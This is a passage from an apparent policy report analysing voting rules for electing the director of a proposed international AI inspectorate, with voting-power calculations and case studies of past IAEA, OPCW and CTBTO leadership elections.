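Other exits had other stated reasons. When the United States left GRECO, which monitors whether states comply with anti-corruption standards, the State Department cited the annual contribution and a lack of "tangible benefits", according to Gulf News' *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel*. The US withdrawal from the World Health Organization fits the participation argument better. Trump accused the organization of demanding unfair payments and of failing to act independently of its member states' political influence, according to the Egyptian newspaper Al-Shorouk. The newspaper also reports that the United States left the UN Human Rights Council in 2018, returned in 2022 and left again in 2025. Changes of president explain that pattern better than any voting rule.

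These cases are evidence that a veto is not enough to keep a superpower in an organization. They are weaker evidence on whether a superpower would join an inspectorate without a veto, because the United States lost little by leaving. Verfassungsblog's *Retreating from Internationalism* (2026) notes that it was already disengaging from some of the 66 bodies. An inspectorate with access to Chinese data centres would offer the United States much more.

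A superpower can also obstruct a body without any vote. All UN members are supposed to have their human rights record reviewed regularly, whether or not they sit on the Human Rights Council. The United States failed to appear for its review in November 2025 and again a year later. The council says it cannot hold a review without the state concerned, and it postponed the American one until January, according to the Los Angeles Times' *UN body agrees to postpone review of U.S. rights record* (2026). Texas Public Radio's *U.S. boycotts U.N. human rights review for second year running* (2026) reports that some UN insiders fear going ahead without the United States would encourage other governments to stay away. An AI inspectorate would face the same problem if a superpower closed its data centres to inspectors. Without a veto over the director, the superpower could still refuse to cooperate,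 but it would have to do so in public.

### Changing interests and unknown stakes

The calculation about joining assumes that a superpower can put a number on its gains and losses. Aghion and colleagues allow opinion to shift after a leader takes office, but only within a range known in advance. Governments negotiating over AI would know much less. A country that is behind has reason to want strict inspectors, so it might help elect a strict director for seven years. If its companies took the lead two years later, it would want lenient inspectors while the strict director was still in office.

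States also disagree about whether a hidden training run would bring a commercial advantage or a catastrophe, so they cannot agree on what an inspection is worth. In the model, greater uncertainty about opinion is a reason to make the leader easier to block. But inspections are worth more if they might prevent a catastrophe, which is a reason to make the director harder to block. States could give the first director a short term and revise the thresholds once they had some experience, though any state that benefited from the original rule would have a reason to oppose the change.

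## Calculations: how far each rule lets a superpower block or decide

It is easy to work out who can block a director when ten states have one vote each, but harder when votes are unequal or the council is larger, because 15 members can split into yes and no votes in 2^15, or 32,768, ways. A voting power index summarizes these possible splits as one number per member.

### Counting swings

A member has a *swing* in a line-up if the candidate wins with that member's vote and loses without it. Suppose A has three votes, B has two and C has one, and a candidate needs four of the six. Three of the eight possible line-ups of yes and no votes elect the candidate: A with B (five votes), A with C (four), and all three together (six). A has a swing in each of them, because B and C have only three votes between them. When all three vote yes, A needs only one of the others, so neither B nor C has a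 swing. B and C therefore have one swing each, which means B has no more power than C despite having twice as many votes.

The *Penrose-Banzhaf index* expresses a member's swings as a probability. A's vote decides the result in three of the four ways B and C can vote, so A's index is 3/4. Many studies then divide each member's swings by the total for all members to get shares that add up to 100 per cent.

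The *Shapley-Shubik index* is the probability that a given member brings the yes side up to the required number when members join it one at a time in random order. Here there are six possible orders. A is that member in the four orders where it comes second or third. In the other two, A comes first, and whoever comes second is that member.

*Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (Coleman, 1968) measures a member's power to stop a decision separately from its power to bring one about. A member's *power to prevent* is the share of passing combinations of votes that would fail if the member switched to no. Its *power to initiate* is the share of failing combinations that would pass if it switched to yes, and is unrelated to the right to nominate a candidate. The *power to act* belongs to the whole body and is the share of all combinations that pass.

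In the formulas below, *n* is the number of members, *s* is the number of swings one member has, *T* is the total number of swings for all members, and *W* is the number of line-ups that pass. For the three-member case, *T* is 5 and *W* is 3.

| Measure | Formula | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penrose-Banzhaf, as a probability | *s* / 2^(*n* − 1) | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Penrose-Banzhaf, as a share | *s* / *T* | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
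| Shapley-Shubik | sum of (*k* − 1)! (*n* − *k*)! / *n*! over the member's swings, where *k* is the number of yes voters | 4/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Power to prevent | *s* / *W* | 3/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Power to initiate | *s* / (2^*n* − *W*) | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| Power of the body to act | *W* / 2^*n* | 3/8 for the whole body | | |

A's power to prevent is 100 per cent, which means A has a veto. The higher a state's power to prevent, the more easily it can paralyse the appointment of a director or protect a captured director from removal.

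### A council of 15

The next table gives Coleman's measures for a council of 15 members, the size that MIRI's draft treaty proposes, with one vote each. Under the third rule, a candidate needs nine votes, including those of all five members with a veto. Both superpowers have a veto.

| Votes needed | Line-ups that pass | Power to act | Superpower's power to prevent | Superpower's power to initiate | Power to prevent of a member without a veto |
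|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 15 | 16,384 | 50% | 20.9% | 20.9% | 20.9% |
| 10 of 15 | 4,944 | 15.1% | 40.5% | 7.2% | 40.5% |
| 9 of 15, with five vetoes | 848 | 2.6% | 100% | 2.7% | 9.9% |
| 15 of 15 | 1 | 0.003% | 100% | 0.003% | none without a veto |

Raising the threshold from eight votes to ten nearly doubles each member's power to prevent a decision and cuts its power to initiate one by about two-thirds. A superpower would accept that exchange if it mainly wants to avoid a hostile director, but not if it wants a particular person in the post.

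The vetoes reduce the ten other members' power to block. Under the ten-vote rule, each of them could stop a passing candidate in 40.5 per cent of cases. With five vetoes, that falls to 9.9 per cent, although a candidate needs one vote fewer.

Nine votes with five vetoes is also the UN Security Council's rule for important decisions. Coleman found that the Security Council was almost immobilized from the start and that its enlargement made it even less able to act. A recount supports this. Before the enlargement in the 1960s, a decision needed seven of 11 votes, including those of all five permanent members, so 57 of the 2,048 possible combinations of yes and no votes passed, or 2.8 per cent. The figure is now 2.6 per cent. Neither figure accounts for abstentions, which matter in practice because a permanent member that abstains does not block a resolution. For the same reason, consensus is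 less strict than the rule in the last row of the table.

The two main indices of voting power give very different values for a veto. A veto holder is about ten times as powerful as an elected member on the Penrose-Banzhaf index (848 swings against 84), but about 105 times as powerful on the Shapley-Shubik index. The Shapley-Shubik index measures how often a member casts the deciding vote when members join in a random order. An elected member does so only if it joins ninth, after all five veto holders, which almost never happens.

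In the calculations so far, every member votes independently. Suppose that one superpower has three allies on the council that always vote as it does, and that a candidate needs ten votes. When the four vote no, the candidate wins only if at least ten of the other 11 members vote yes. The group's power to prevent is 97.7 per cent, against 40.5 per cent for a single member. Three dependable allies therefore let a superpower block candidates almost as effectively as a formal veto would, and a treaty can't forbid such alliances.

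### Two superpowers with 30 votes each

Now suppose votes are weighted by computing power. A and B have 30 votes each and ten other states have four each, giving 100 votes in total and 4,096 possible line-ups.

| Rule | Needed to appoint | Power to act | Superpower's power to prevent | Small state's power to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted, simple majority | 51 votes | 43.8% | 57.0% | 14.0% |
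| Weighted, two-thirds | 67 votes | 24.8% | 99.8% | 1.1% |
| Weighted, three-quarters | 75 votes | 20.7% | 100% | 9.9% |
| Double majority | 51 votes and 7 of 12 states | 34.4% | 45.2% | 26.8% |

With a simple majority, as in the ten-state body, A and B together can impose a director, but neither can block one alone. If they back different candidates, each needs six of the ten small states to win.

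At two-thirds, neither superpower can block alone, since the other members' 70 votes still exceed 67. But either can block with the help of one small state. If A and one small state vote no, only 66 votes remain. A superpower's power to prevent is therefore 99.8 per cent, even though the treaty gives it no veto. A drafter who checked only whether one state can block alone would pass this rule as safe, although a superpower would need to win over only one government out of ten.

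At three-quarters, each superpower can block alone, but each small state's vote matters more often than at two-thirds. A and B together need four small states to reach 75 votes. They need only two to reach 67, and almost any line-up contains two.

Reducing the superpowers' weights would help more than fine-tuning the threshold. If A and B had 20 votes each and the ten others had six each, a superpower would need three partners to block a two-thirds vote instead of one. The superpowers would probably object that a combined 40 per cent of the votes is too little for states that own most of the world's advanced chips.

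A double majority (51 votes and seven of the 12 states) again lets the two superpowers block together but not alone. To appoint someone, they need five other states. Each small state's power to prevent nearly doubles, from 14.0 to 26.8 per cent. If the rule required two-thirds of the weighted votes instead of 51, a superpower could still block with one partner, so the seven-state requirement would not remove the near-veto.

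The treaty also has to specify who counts as a member in the second count. *Double majority decision making at the IMF* (2007), a briefing by the Bretton Woods Project, which monitors the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank, supported a double majority for the IMF's board. It argued that the reform would not change the balance of power if the second majority were of board chairs instead of member states. Most chairs represent several countries, so a majority of chairs may not represent a majority of countries.

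### When a member has a veto or control

These results follow from two conditions. Let *V* be the total number of votes, *q* the number needed and *v* the number held by a member or a group that votes together. The member or group can block a decision if *V* − *v* < *q*, because the rest can't reach the threshold. It can decide without help if *v* ≥ *q*. Under a double majority, it can block if it meets the first condition in either count, but it can decide without help only if it meets the second condition in both.

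A veto therefore takes more than a third of the votes at a two-thirds threshold, more than a quarter at three-quarters and more than 15 per cent at 85 per cent. If the treaty counts only votes cast, absences can create a veto. In the 30-30 body, if three small states are absent, *V* falls to 88. Each superpower then has 34 per cent of the votes cast and can block a two-thirds vote alone.

A state whose voting weight is shrinking can keep its veto by getting the threshold raised. The United States did this at the IMF in 1969, when members raised the threshold for the most important decisions from 80 to 85 per cent. The change let the United States reduce its financial contribution and keep its veto (Leech 2002, *Voting power in the governance of the International Monetary Fund*). The same could happen under a treaty that lets members amend the weights and the threshold separately.

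A state can also have votes but no power. Leech gives the example of Luxembourg, which had one vote in the council of the European Economic Community until 1973. A decision needed 12 of 17 votes, and the other five countries had two or four votes each. The number of votes they cast in favour was therefore always even, so it could never be 11, the only number at which Luxembourg's vote would have decided the result.

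### What Leech found at the IMF

Leech, a British economist, calculated voting power at the IMF using the 1999 voting weights, when the United States had about 17.5 per cent of the votes and Japan had the next largest share, 6.3 per cent. The IMF's executive board elects the Managing Director and makes ordinary decisions by simple majority. Under that rule, Leech found that the United States had 22.3 per cent of the voting power on the board, measured by the Penrose-Banzhaf share, and that every other director had a slightly smaller share of the power than of the votes. On the board of governors, which then included all 178 member countries, the American share of voting power was 25.4 per cent.

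Leech then varied the threshold in the board of governors:

| Threshold | Power to act | US power to prevent | US power to initiate | Japan's power to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 76.4% | 76.4% | 16.7% |
| 60% | 21.9% | 98.3% | 27.6% | 41.1% |
| 70% | 3.2% | 99.99% | 3.3% | 79.4% |
| 85% | 0.0012% | 100% | 0.0012% | 99.8% |

Raising the threshold above 60 per cent gives the United States little extra blocking power, because it already has nearly all of it, and takes away almost all of its power to get anything approved. In 1943 John Maynard Keynes, who led the British delegation in the negotiations that created the IMF, warned the Americans that the four-fifths threshold they wanted would also let groups of smaller countries block American proposals. Leech concluded that the United States would have more influence if the IMF decided everything by simple majority.

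That advice would not suit a superpower that wants few inspections. Leech's finding that the largest member has a larger share of the power than of the votes also doesn't carry over to an AI body, because the IMF has one very large member and an AI body would have two. In the 30-30 example, each superpower has 30 per cent of the votes but only 22.4 per cent of the power under a simple majority, because the two often cancel each other out.

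Leech also calculated the voting weights that would give each country a share of power equal to its existing share of the votes. The United States would need 14.1 per cent of the votes for ordinary decisions by the governors, but 69.8 per cent for decisions that require an 85 per cent majority. An AI treaty with two thresholds, such as a simple majority for budgets and two-thirds for decisions about the director, would therefore distribute power among its members differently for each kind of decision.

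More recent weights give much the same result. Petróczy (2025), in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, calculated that the United States, with 16.5 per cent of the votes, has 23.3 per cent of the power under a simple majority. At an 85 per cent threshold, the United States, China and Japan each have 2.9 per cent. Power matches votes most closely at a threshold of 58 or 59 per cent. But only about a quarter of the possible combinations of votes for and against would pass a proposal at that level, so a fairer distribution of power would mean more failed votes.

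### More than two candidates

All these figures assume a yes-no vote, but states often choose a director from several candidates, and then the balloting method matters too. *Influence in Weighted Committees* (Kurz, Mayer and Napel, 2019) describes a hiring committee of three groups, with six, five and three members. When there are two candidates, any two groups can outvote the third, so all three are equally powerful, but with more candidates their power differs. In one example with five candidates, the same 14 people with the same preferences choose a different candidate under each of four methods: electing whoever has the most votes, holding a runoff, comparing candidates in pairs, and awarding points for each ranking.

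Kurz and colleagues extended the Penrose-Banzhaf index to such choices. Their version is 0 for a member whose preferences never matter and 1 for a dictator. They applied it to the election of an IMF Managing Director from three candidates, using the vote shares in force since 2016:

| Balloting method | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Most votes wins | 0.703 | 0.197 |
| Runoff if nobody has half the votes | 0.665 | 0.221 |
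| Comparison of candidates in pairs | 0.679 | 0.214 |

With three candidates, the largest member does best if the candidate with the most votes wins outright, because the other members may split their votes between the other two. Everyone else does better with a runoff. The differences are small, but Kurz and colleagues report that the IMF had not specified which method its "majority of the votes cast" meant in this case and did not tell them when they asked. A treaty for an AI inspectorate should specify the method in advance, because a superpower would know which one it preferred as soon as it saw the list of candidates.

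### Whether equally likely line-ups resemble politics

The Penrose-Banzhaf index and Coleman's measures treat every combination of yes and no votes as equally likely, as if each member tossed a coin. Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx (2002), in *The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power*, point out that the indices are often presented as pure mathematics although they depend on a statistical model of how people vote. If members did vote by coin toss, large majorities would be rare.

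Real councils often agree by large majorities. Leech calculates that if the IMF's governors voted by coin toss, they would reach an 85 per cent majority about once in 80,000 votes. Yet in December 2023 they approved an increase in members' quotas, which requires that majority. Japan's power to prevent of 99.8 per cent looks equally unrealistic, because the few coin-toss votes that reach 85 per cent barely do so and therefore need Japan. A proposal with 95 per cent support would pass without it.

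The results for the council of 15 are very different if each member independently has an 80 per cent chance of supporting a candidate. The candidate then wins 99.6 per cent of the time when eight votes are needed, 93.9 per cent when ten are needed, 32.7 per cent when nine are needed and five members hold vetoes, and 3.5 per cent under unanimity. The four rules keep the same order as before, but raising the threshold from eight votes to ten now reduces the candidate's chance only a little, while adding vetoes reduces it a lot. This assumption is probably more realistic for a body whose members mostly want a director.

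Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested the coin-toss assumption on American and European elections and rejected it. If voters tossed coins, the chance of casting the deciding vote would be inversely proportional to the square root of the number of voters. In the data, it was roughly inversely proportional to the number itself. The assumption therefore overestimates how often large electorates produce close results and how much power their voters have. A council of 15 governments is far smaller than an electorate of millions, so this is stronger evidence against the assumption than against any particular figure for a council.

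The choice of index can matter more than the voting rule. Petróczy considers a body in which one member has 20 per cent of the votes and 200 equal small members share the rest. The large member has 97.7 per cent of the power by the Penrose-Banzhaf share and 24.9 per cent by Shapley-Shubik. Penrose-Banzhaf treats each member's vote as an independent coin toss, so the small members split almost evenly and the large member decides nearly every time. Petróczy prefers this index for the IMF, partly because Leech found that Shapley-Shubik understates the influence of large shareholders in companies. But 200 governments would not split so evenly if half of them belonged to two or three blocs.

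The political scientists Geoffrey Garrett and George Tsebelis (1999) object to power indices altogether. In *Why Resist the Temptation to Apply Power Indices to the European Union?*, they argue that the indices either leave out what governments want or include it in ways that give unstable results, and that they cannot capture the power to set the agenda. The second problem is serious when appointing a director, because a count of assembly votes misses the power of a council that proposes the only candidate.

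Garrett and Tsebelis's second article, *More Reasons to Resist the Temptation of Power Indices* (1999), adds that treating outcomes as equally likely makes the result depend on how one divides them. A renewal vote illustrates this. If the outcomes are "keep the director" and "replace the director", each has a probability of one half. If there are two possible successors and each counts as a separate outcome, the director's chance of staying falls to a third, although nothing about the vote has changed.

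Leech replies that the indices are a tool for designing institutions, not a model of behaviour. They describe what a set of rules makes possible before anyone knows the issues or the alliances. He also argues that the distribution of votes matters even when nobody calls a vote, as is usual at the IMF, because members bargain knowing who would win. *Standard Voting Power Indices Work* offers some experimental support. It reports that when participants bargained in supervised online chat rooms, two standard indices reflected the power of their blocks of votes, while proportionality did not. However, the experimenters had tried to remove every political force except the trading of votes, so the conditions favoured the indices.

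The reply is convincing for comparisons between rules. It is reasonable to conclude that requiring ten of 15 votes makes agreement much easier than giving five members vetoes, though 15.1 per cent should not be read as the chance that a council will agree on a director. The reply is weaker where designers already know something about the alliances. For example, drafters of an AI treaty would not assume that the United States and China vote independently of each other.

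The count can take this into account by including only line-ups in which the two superpowers disagree. In the 30-30 body there are 2,048 of these. At a two-thirds threshold only two of them elect a director, because one superpower then needs all ten small states. At three-quarters none do. The simple weighted majority and the double majority both elect a director in 772, or 37.7 per cent, since the winning superpower needs six small states under either rule. In the council of 15 with one vote each and a ten-vote threshold, disagreement between two members only reduces the share of passing line-ups from 15.1 to 13.3 per cent. With these weights, then, adding a majority of states to a simple weighted majority does not change the result when the superpowers disagree, and it protects the other ten states only when A and B have agreed on a candidate.

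## Election records of the nuclear and chemical weapons inspectorates

The IAEA's Board of Governors chooses a Director General much as the council in MIRI's draft would choose its director. The Board has 35 members with one vote each, and a candidate needs two-thirds, so if everyone votes, 24 members can appoint a candidate and 12 can block one. The governments on the Board lobby one another and make promises that they sometimes break, as American diplomats described in their reports home in 2009.

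### How the IAEA appoints its head

The IAEA's Statute, its founding treaty, provides that the Board appoints the Director General for four years with the approval of the General Conference, the annual meeting of all member states. That clause doesn't specify a majority, but Rule 36 of the *Rules and Procedures of the Board of Governors* requires two-thirds of the members present and voting. Rule 38 treats members that abstain as not voting, so a candidate needs at least two yes votes for every no vote, however many members abstain. The quorum is 24 governors. If only 24 attended and all voted, 16 votes could appoint a Director General and nine could block one.

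The Board could lower this threshold without amending the Statute, but changing the Board's rules also takes two-thirds of those voting, so twelve members can block a change to the threshold as well.

According to *The IAEA* (Rauf 2019), the Board's chair first looks for a candidate whom everyone accepts and may hold informal, non-binding straw polls. If that fails, the Board votes in secret and drops the candidate with the fewest votes after each round until two remain. It then holds up to three run-offs. If neither candidate wins two-thirds of the vote, the Board picks a "leading candidate" by simple majority and then votes yes or no on that person alone. If that person is rejected, the Board votes on the other candidate. If both fail, the chair reopens nominations.

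### Amano against Minty in 2009

Mohamed ElBaradei of Egypt was due to leave office on 30 November 2009. Japan nominated Yukiya Amano and South Africa nominated Abdul Samad Minty, who both represented their countries on the Board. Industrialized states mostly backed Amano and developing states mostly backed Minty, according to International Business Times' *Vote impasse reopens race to head U.N. atom watchdog*.

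| Date | Ballot | Result | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March | First run-off | Amano 21, Minty 14 | 24 |
| 26 March | Second and third run-offs | Amano 20, Minty 15 each time | 24 |
| 27 March | Choice of leading candidate | Amano 23, Minty 12 | Simple majority |
| 27 March | Yes or no on Amano | 22 yes, 12 no, 1 abstention | 23 |
| 27 March | Yes or no on Minty | 15 yes, 19 no, 1 abstention | 23 |
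| 2 July | Three candidates | Amano 20, Minty 10, Echávarri 5 | 24 |
| 2 July | Three run-offs | Amano 23, Minty 12 each time | 24 |
| 2 July | Choice of leading candidate | Amano 23, Minty 12 | Simple majority |
| 2 July | Yes or no on Amano | 23 yes, 11 no, 1 abstention | 23 |

The first day's vote counts come from the UN Audiovisual Library's *IAEA / ELECTIONS* (2009). The second day's come from the US Mission in Vienna's *IAEA/DG* (2009), a confidential cable that WikiLeaks later published.

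Amano won 23 of the 35 votes on 27 March, or 65.7 per cent, just under two-thirds, but that ballot only decided which candidate would face a yes-or-no vote first. In the yes-or-no vote one member abstained, so he needed 23 of the 34 votes counted for a two-thirds majority, and he got 22. The abstaining member's support would not have been enough, because he would then have had 23 votes out of 35 and needed 24. He needed one of the 12 members who voted no to vote yes or abstain. An abstention would have been enough because 22 is exactly two-thirds of 33.

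The Board's chair, Taous Feroukhi of Algeria, reopened nominations, hoping for a candidate whom both rich and poor countries could accept. Japan renominated Amano, South Africa renominated Minty, and Spain, Slovenia and Belgium put up new candidates. The IAEA (2009) reported that in a straw poll on 9 June, Amano received 20 votes, Minty 11 and Luis Echávarri of Spain four. The Slovenian and Belgian candidates received none and withdrew.

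On 2 July the Board eliminated Echávarri. Amano then beat Minty 23 to 12, as in March, in three run-offs and in the vote to choose a leading candidate. In the yes-or-no vote, one of Minty's supporters abstained. Amano's 23 votes were therefore 67.6 per cent of the 34 cast, which gave him the two-thirds majority he needed. World Nuclear News' *Amano in the frame for IAEA leadership* (2009) explained the effect of the abstention correctly, but UN News' *Japanese official chosen to head UN atomic watchdog* wrongly reported 23 votes as two-thirds of the 35-member Board.

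Under this rule, persuading an opponent to abstain helps a candidate as much as winning the votes of two members who would otherwise have abstained. An abstention is also easier to ask for than a vote, because a government that had promised to support Minty could abstain rather than vote for his rival.

### The members who blocked Amano

The ballots were secret, so any list of who voted how is an estimate. *IAEA/DG RACE*, an April 2009 cable from the US Mission in Vienna, put South Africa, Brazil, India, Cuba, Egypt and Algeria at the core of the group that had blocked Amano. The mission thought that Russia, China, Argentina, Malaysia, Mexico and the Philippines had joined them, and that Britain might have too. If that is right, Russia and China, both permanent members of the UN Security Council, still needed ten other countries to block him. The United States worked for his election but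 could not prevent the March deadlock.

By July some of the voting had become tactical. According to the US Mission in Vienna's *IAEA/DG RACE* (2009), Russia and Spain supported Echávarri in the first round and then switched to Minty to block Amano. The same cable named India as the likely abstainer. Eight days later, the mission's *IAEA/DG* (2009) recorded a different explanation from Amano, who credited American influence on Argentina. Japan could identify only ten of the 12 states that had voted for Minty in the run-offs.

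The secret ballot made promises of votes hard to enforce. Before the ballots on 27 March, Japan believed it had pledges from about 24 governments. Amano was sceptical, because Japan had held much the same pledges the day before and he had received only 20 or 21 votes. He told the Americans this meant that "some are lying". A superpower lobbying a small state in a secret ballot would have the same difficulty enforcing a promise.

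Overnight lobbying still made some difference. Between the two days of voting in March, Japan approached 20 Board members, and its prime minister telephoned the president of Brazil to ask, without success, for an abstention. Amano gained two or three votes. Rauf, who had headed the IAEA office responsible for verification policy, wants the Board to drop the yes-or-no votes and hold all rounds without a break, because pauses give governments time to trade votes for jobs, loans or paid visits. His concern is reasonable, but without yes-or-no votes the Board could be unable to choose anyone. In July it voted 23 to 12 four times in a row, and only the yes-or-no ballot broke the deadlock.

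### The 2019 election of Grossi

Amano died in office on 18 July 2019. Four candidates sought to succeed him: Rafael Grossi of Argentina, Cornel Feruta of Romania, Lassina Zerbo of Burkina Faso and Marta Žiaková of Slovakia. Feruta was already acting Director General.

| Ballot in October 2019 | Grossi | Feruta | Zerbo | Žiaková |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw poll | 15 | 14 | 4 | 0 |
| First formal ballot | 15 | 14 | 5 | – |
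| Second | 16 | 17 | – | – |
| Third | 20 | 14 | – | – |
| Final, 29 October | 24 | 10 | – | – |

The IAEA (2019) announced the result of each vote. *Argentine Selected to Lead IAEA* (Webb and Kimball, 2019) reported that one member abstained in the final ballot. Grossi therefore needed 23 votes, and he received 24.

Feruta's 14 votes in the third ballot were more than enough to block. Minty's supporters in 2009 had held out with 12, but four of Feruta's supporters gave up before the next vote. No leaked cables describe this election, and it is unclear whether those four governments changed their minds, received something in return or wanted to fill the post. The number of states able to block therefore does not reliably predict whether they will. Their decision also depends on how strongly they object to the leading candidate, and Grossi and Feruta did not divide rich from poor countries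 as Amano and Minty had.

Feruta lost the election even though he was acting head. This is mild evidence against the worry that a state can install its preferred director by prolonging a vacancy under a friendly deputy, but this vacancy was short and nobody had created it deliberately.

### Was Amano Washington's man?

The United States supported the winner in both elections. It lobbied for Amano and, according to Nuclear Engineering International, backed Grossi from the start, as did Brazil. This is weak evidence that the United States controlled the outcomes, because a random choice between the two finalists in each election would have matched both winners one time in four.

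The cables are more troubling. In October 2009, before Amano took office, the American ambassador reported that Amano was "solidly in the U.S. court" on every key strategic decision, including senior appointments and Iran's alleged nuclear weapons programme (US Mission in Vienna, *IAEA*, 2009). According to the July cable, Amano advised the United States to keep the post of deputy for management, which an American held, and offered it a senior job in nuclear security. He also intended to replace Rauf with somebody closer to his own thinking, which is relevant to weighing Rauf's later criticism of the agency. The diplomats welcomed the planned replacement and saw the months before Amano took office as a chance to shape his views.

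The same cables also contain contrary evidence. Amano told the ambassador that developing countries were right to expect a fair-minded and independent Director General and that he would have to make concessions to them. He planned to appoint another Russian as deputy for nuclear energy, a post that Russia insisted on keeping. He said the IAEA's role towards Iran was to carry out an inspection agreement as a neutral party. The phrase about the "U.S. court" is the ambassador's summary, and an ambassador has reason to report good relations with a new agency head. Fox News reported that when journalists asked Amano about the cable in December 2010, he declined to discuss it but insisted that his investigation of Iran was factual and objective.

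Amano's agreement with Washington also does not mean that he depended on it. He seems to have held these views as a candidate, and many of the states that voted for him probably shared them. A superpower that helps elect someone who already agrees with it has less need to threaten or reward them afterwards. The voting rule gives only limited protection against a superpower helping to elect a like-minded candidate, because a candidate can win the required two-thirds of the votes without the support of every major power.

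The Japan Times (2017) reported that the Board gave Amano a third term in 2017 without a vote, meaning that no country expressed opposition. So either Russia and China did not consider him partial enough to contest his reappointment, or they saw no chance of defeating him. The third term broke his campaign promise to serve only two, a limit the United States had favoured for all such posts.

The largest gap in this evidence for an AI inspectorate is that the IAEA mainly inspects countries without nuclear weapons. Amano's most sensitive findings were about Iran and Syria. He may have been close to Washington, but the United States had little to fear from his inspectors. The director of an AI body would have to judge American and Chinese data centres, so each superpower would gain far more from a friendly director and have much more reason to block one friendly to its rival.

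### How the OPCW agreed on Dallafior

At the OPCW, the executive council recommends a candidate for director-general, and the conference of all member states appoints the director-general for a four-year term, renewable once. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires the conference to seek consensus first, but if that fails, the conference can decide by a two-thirds majority of members present and voting. One objecting state can therefore force a vote in the conference but cannot block the appointment by itself.

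In March 2025 the OPCW's Executive Council adopted a timetable that required it to recommend a successor to Director-General Fernando Arias of Spain by October. Eleven people stood. After ten straw polls, the council agreed on Sabrina Dallafior of Switzerland, according to the German Permanent Representation to the OPCW's *110th Executive Council under German chairmanship* (2025). The German ambassador had chaired the council session, and his mission called the process transparent and inclusive but also challenging. On 10 October the council recommended Dallafior to the Conference of the States Parties for a term from 25 July 2026 to 24 July 2030 (OPCW, *Recommendation to the Conference of the States Parties*, 2025). The conference chose her on 27 November, according to Kimball's *OPCW Names New Director-General* (2026).

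Straw polls let governments withdraw weak candidates before a public defeat. They also show a council which candidate has the fewest determined opponents, which a single formal vote can't do. Settling on one candidate nine months before the term began was a considerable success for this method, since a field of 11 could easily have split the council into regional groups.

It is much less certain that no great power exercised a veto. Outsiders cannot tell whether the other ten candidates lacked support or whether a private objection defeated one of them. The 2009 ballots were bitter, but they are better evidence because they record how many states opposed each candidate.

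### Who sits on the council

Russia had no seat on the council when the council settled on Dallafior. It had lost a council election for the first time in 2023 and lost again in 2024. In November 2025, in the same week as Dallafior's appointment, the conference rejected Russia for a third year in a row and elected Slovenia with 122 votes, Slovakia with 107 and Ukraine with 99. *Ukraine elected to Executive Council of Organisation for Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* (Krychkovska, 2025) quotes these figures from Ukraine's foreign minister.

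Russia's two earlier defeats had kept it off the council, so it could neither vote on the recommendation nor withhold its agreement. The November defeat came too late to affect the recommendation. Russia had a strong interest in the choice because the OPCW was investigating the use of riot-control agents in the war in Ukraine. After her appointment, Dallafior promised to investigate all credible allegations. A voting threshold cannot help a state that has no vote, and Russia lost its vote through separate council elections, with no change to the rule for appointing the Director-General.

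The IAEA is more protective of its leading members. Its outgoing Board designates some of the next Board's members, chiefly the states most advanced in nuclear technology, and the General Conference elects the others. The chairman opened a 1991 debate, recorded in the IAEA's *Rule and Policy on the Appointment of the Director General* (1991), by reporting that most of the governors he had consulted considered the Board representative of all the main regions and political groups, and wanted to keep it free to choose the best person. The Philippine governor complained that the designated states were in fact permanent members and that major decisions could not pass without their approval, although none had a formal veto. He added that in more than 30 years every Director General had come from the United States or Sweden.

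The complaint about nationality is weaker now, because the next three heads came from Egypt, Japan and Argentina, but the complaint about seats is still relevant. If an AI treaty required the United States and China to stand for election to the council, other states could exclude whichever had more opponents, and the excluded country might stop admitting inspectors. MIRI's permanent seats avoid that risk. They also ensure that both countries take part in every vote on a director who inspects them, a guarantee that the OPCW's rules did not give Russia.

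### One vote short at the test-ban organisation

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs a worldwide network of sensors that detect nuclear explosions. Its member states choose its head, the Executive Secretary, directly, without a small council in between. They normally decide by consensus, but in October 2020 they decided a matter by a two-thirds vote for the first time in the organisation's 24 years, according to PassBlue's *Bickering at the Nuclear Test-Ban Organization Reflects Global Hardening* (2020). Members disagreed over whether states with unpaid dues could vote in the coming election.

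The incumbent, Lassina Zerbo, who had also stood for the IAEA post in 2019, wanted a third term. No rule forbade it, but the United States and many others favoured a limit of two. *States Fail to Agree on CTBTO Leader* (Kimball, 2021) reports that only the 141 members with full voting rights could take part in the vote on 18 December. Zerbo's challenger, Robert Floyd of Australia, received 91 votes to 46, with three abstentions. Two-thirds of the 137 votes that counted was 91.33, so Floyd needed 92 and fell one vote short.

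The chair reopened nominations, and the members voted again in May 2021. Floyd won in the fifth round by 96 votes to 48, with two abstentions. *Australian, Dr Robert Floyd, elected to lead nuclear test-ban body* (The New Daily, 2021) reproduced this tally, which Floyd had posted himself. He received exactly two-thirds of the yes and no votes, so he would have lost if either abstaining state had voted against him.

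When one vote decides the outcome, the list of eligible voters can matter as much as the campaign. If a treaty suspends the votes of members in arrears, a rich state has a reason to pay its allies' debts shortly before an election, and a superpower withholding its contribution in protest could lose its own vote. CTBTO members had to decide during the contest who could vote, so an AI treaty should settle this well before anyone knows the candidates.

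### Why the deadlocks did not leave an empty chair

Both failed elections took place months before the post fell vacant. ElBaradei had eight months left to serve when the IAEA's Board rejected Amano in March 2009, and Zerbo had seven when Floyd did not get enough votes. The members had time to start again, and each body chose a successor before the incumbent's term ended. The IAEA did go without an appointed head for four and a half months in 2019, but that was because its head had died, not because a vote was blocked.

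An early first ballot is therefore an easy precaution against deadlock, and an AI treaty could require one eight or nine months before a term ends. It would do little against a superpower that preferred to have no director. Minty's supporters and Zerbo, who still hoped for a third term, were blocking one candidate to get another, so they had a reason to settle eventually. Under the IAEA's procedure, 12 determined governments could have kept rejecting every candidate past 30 November 2009, and the procedure had no provision for lowering the threshold.

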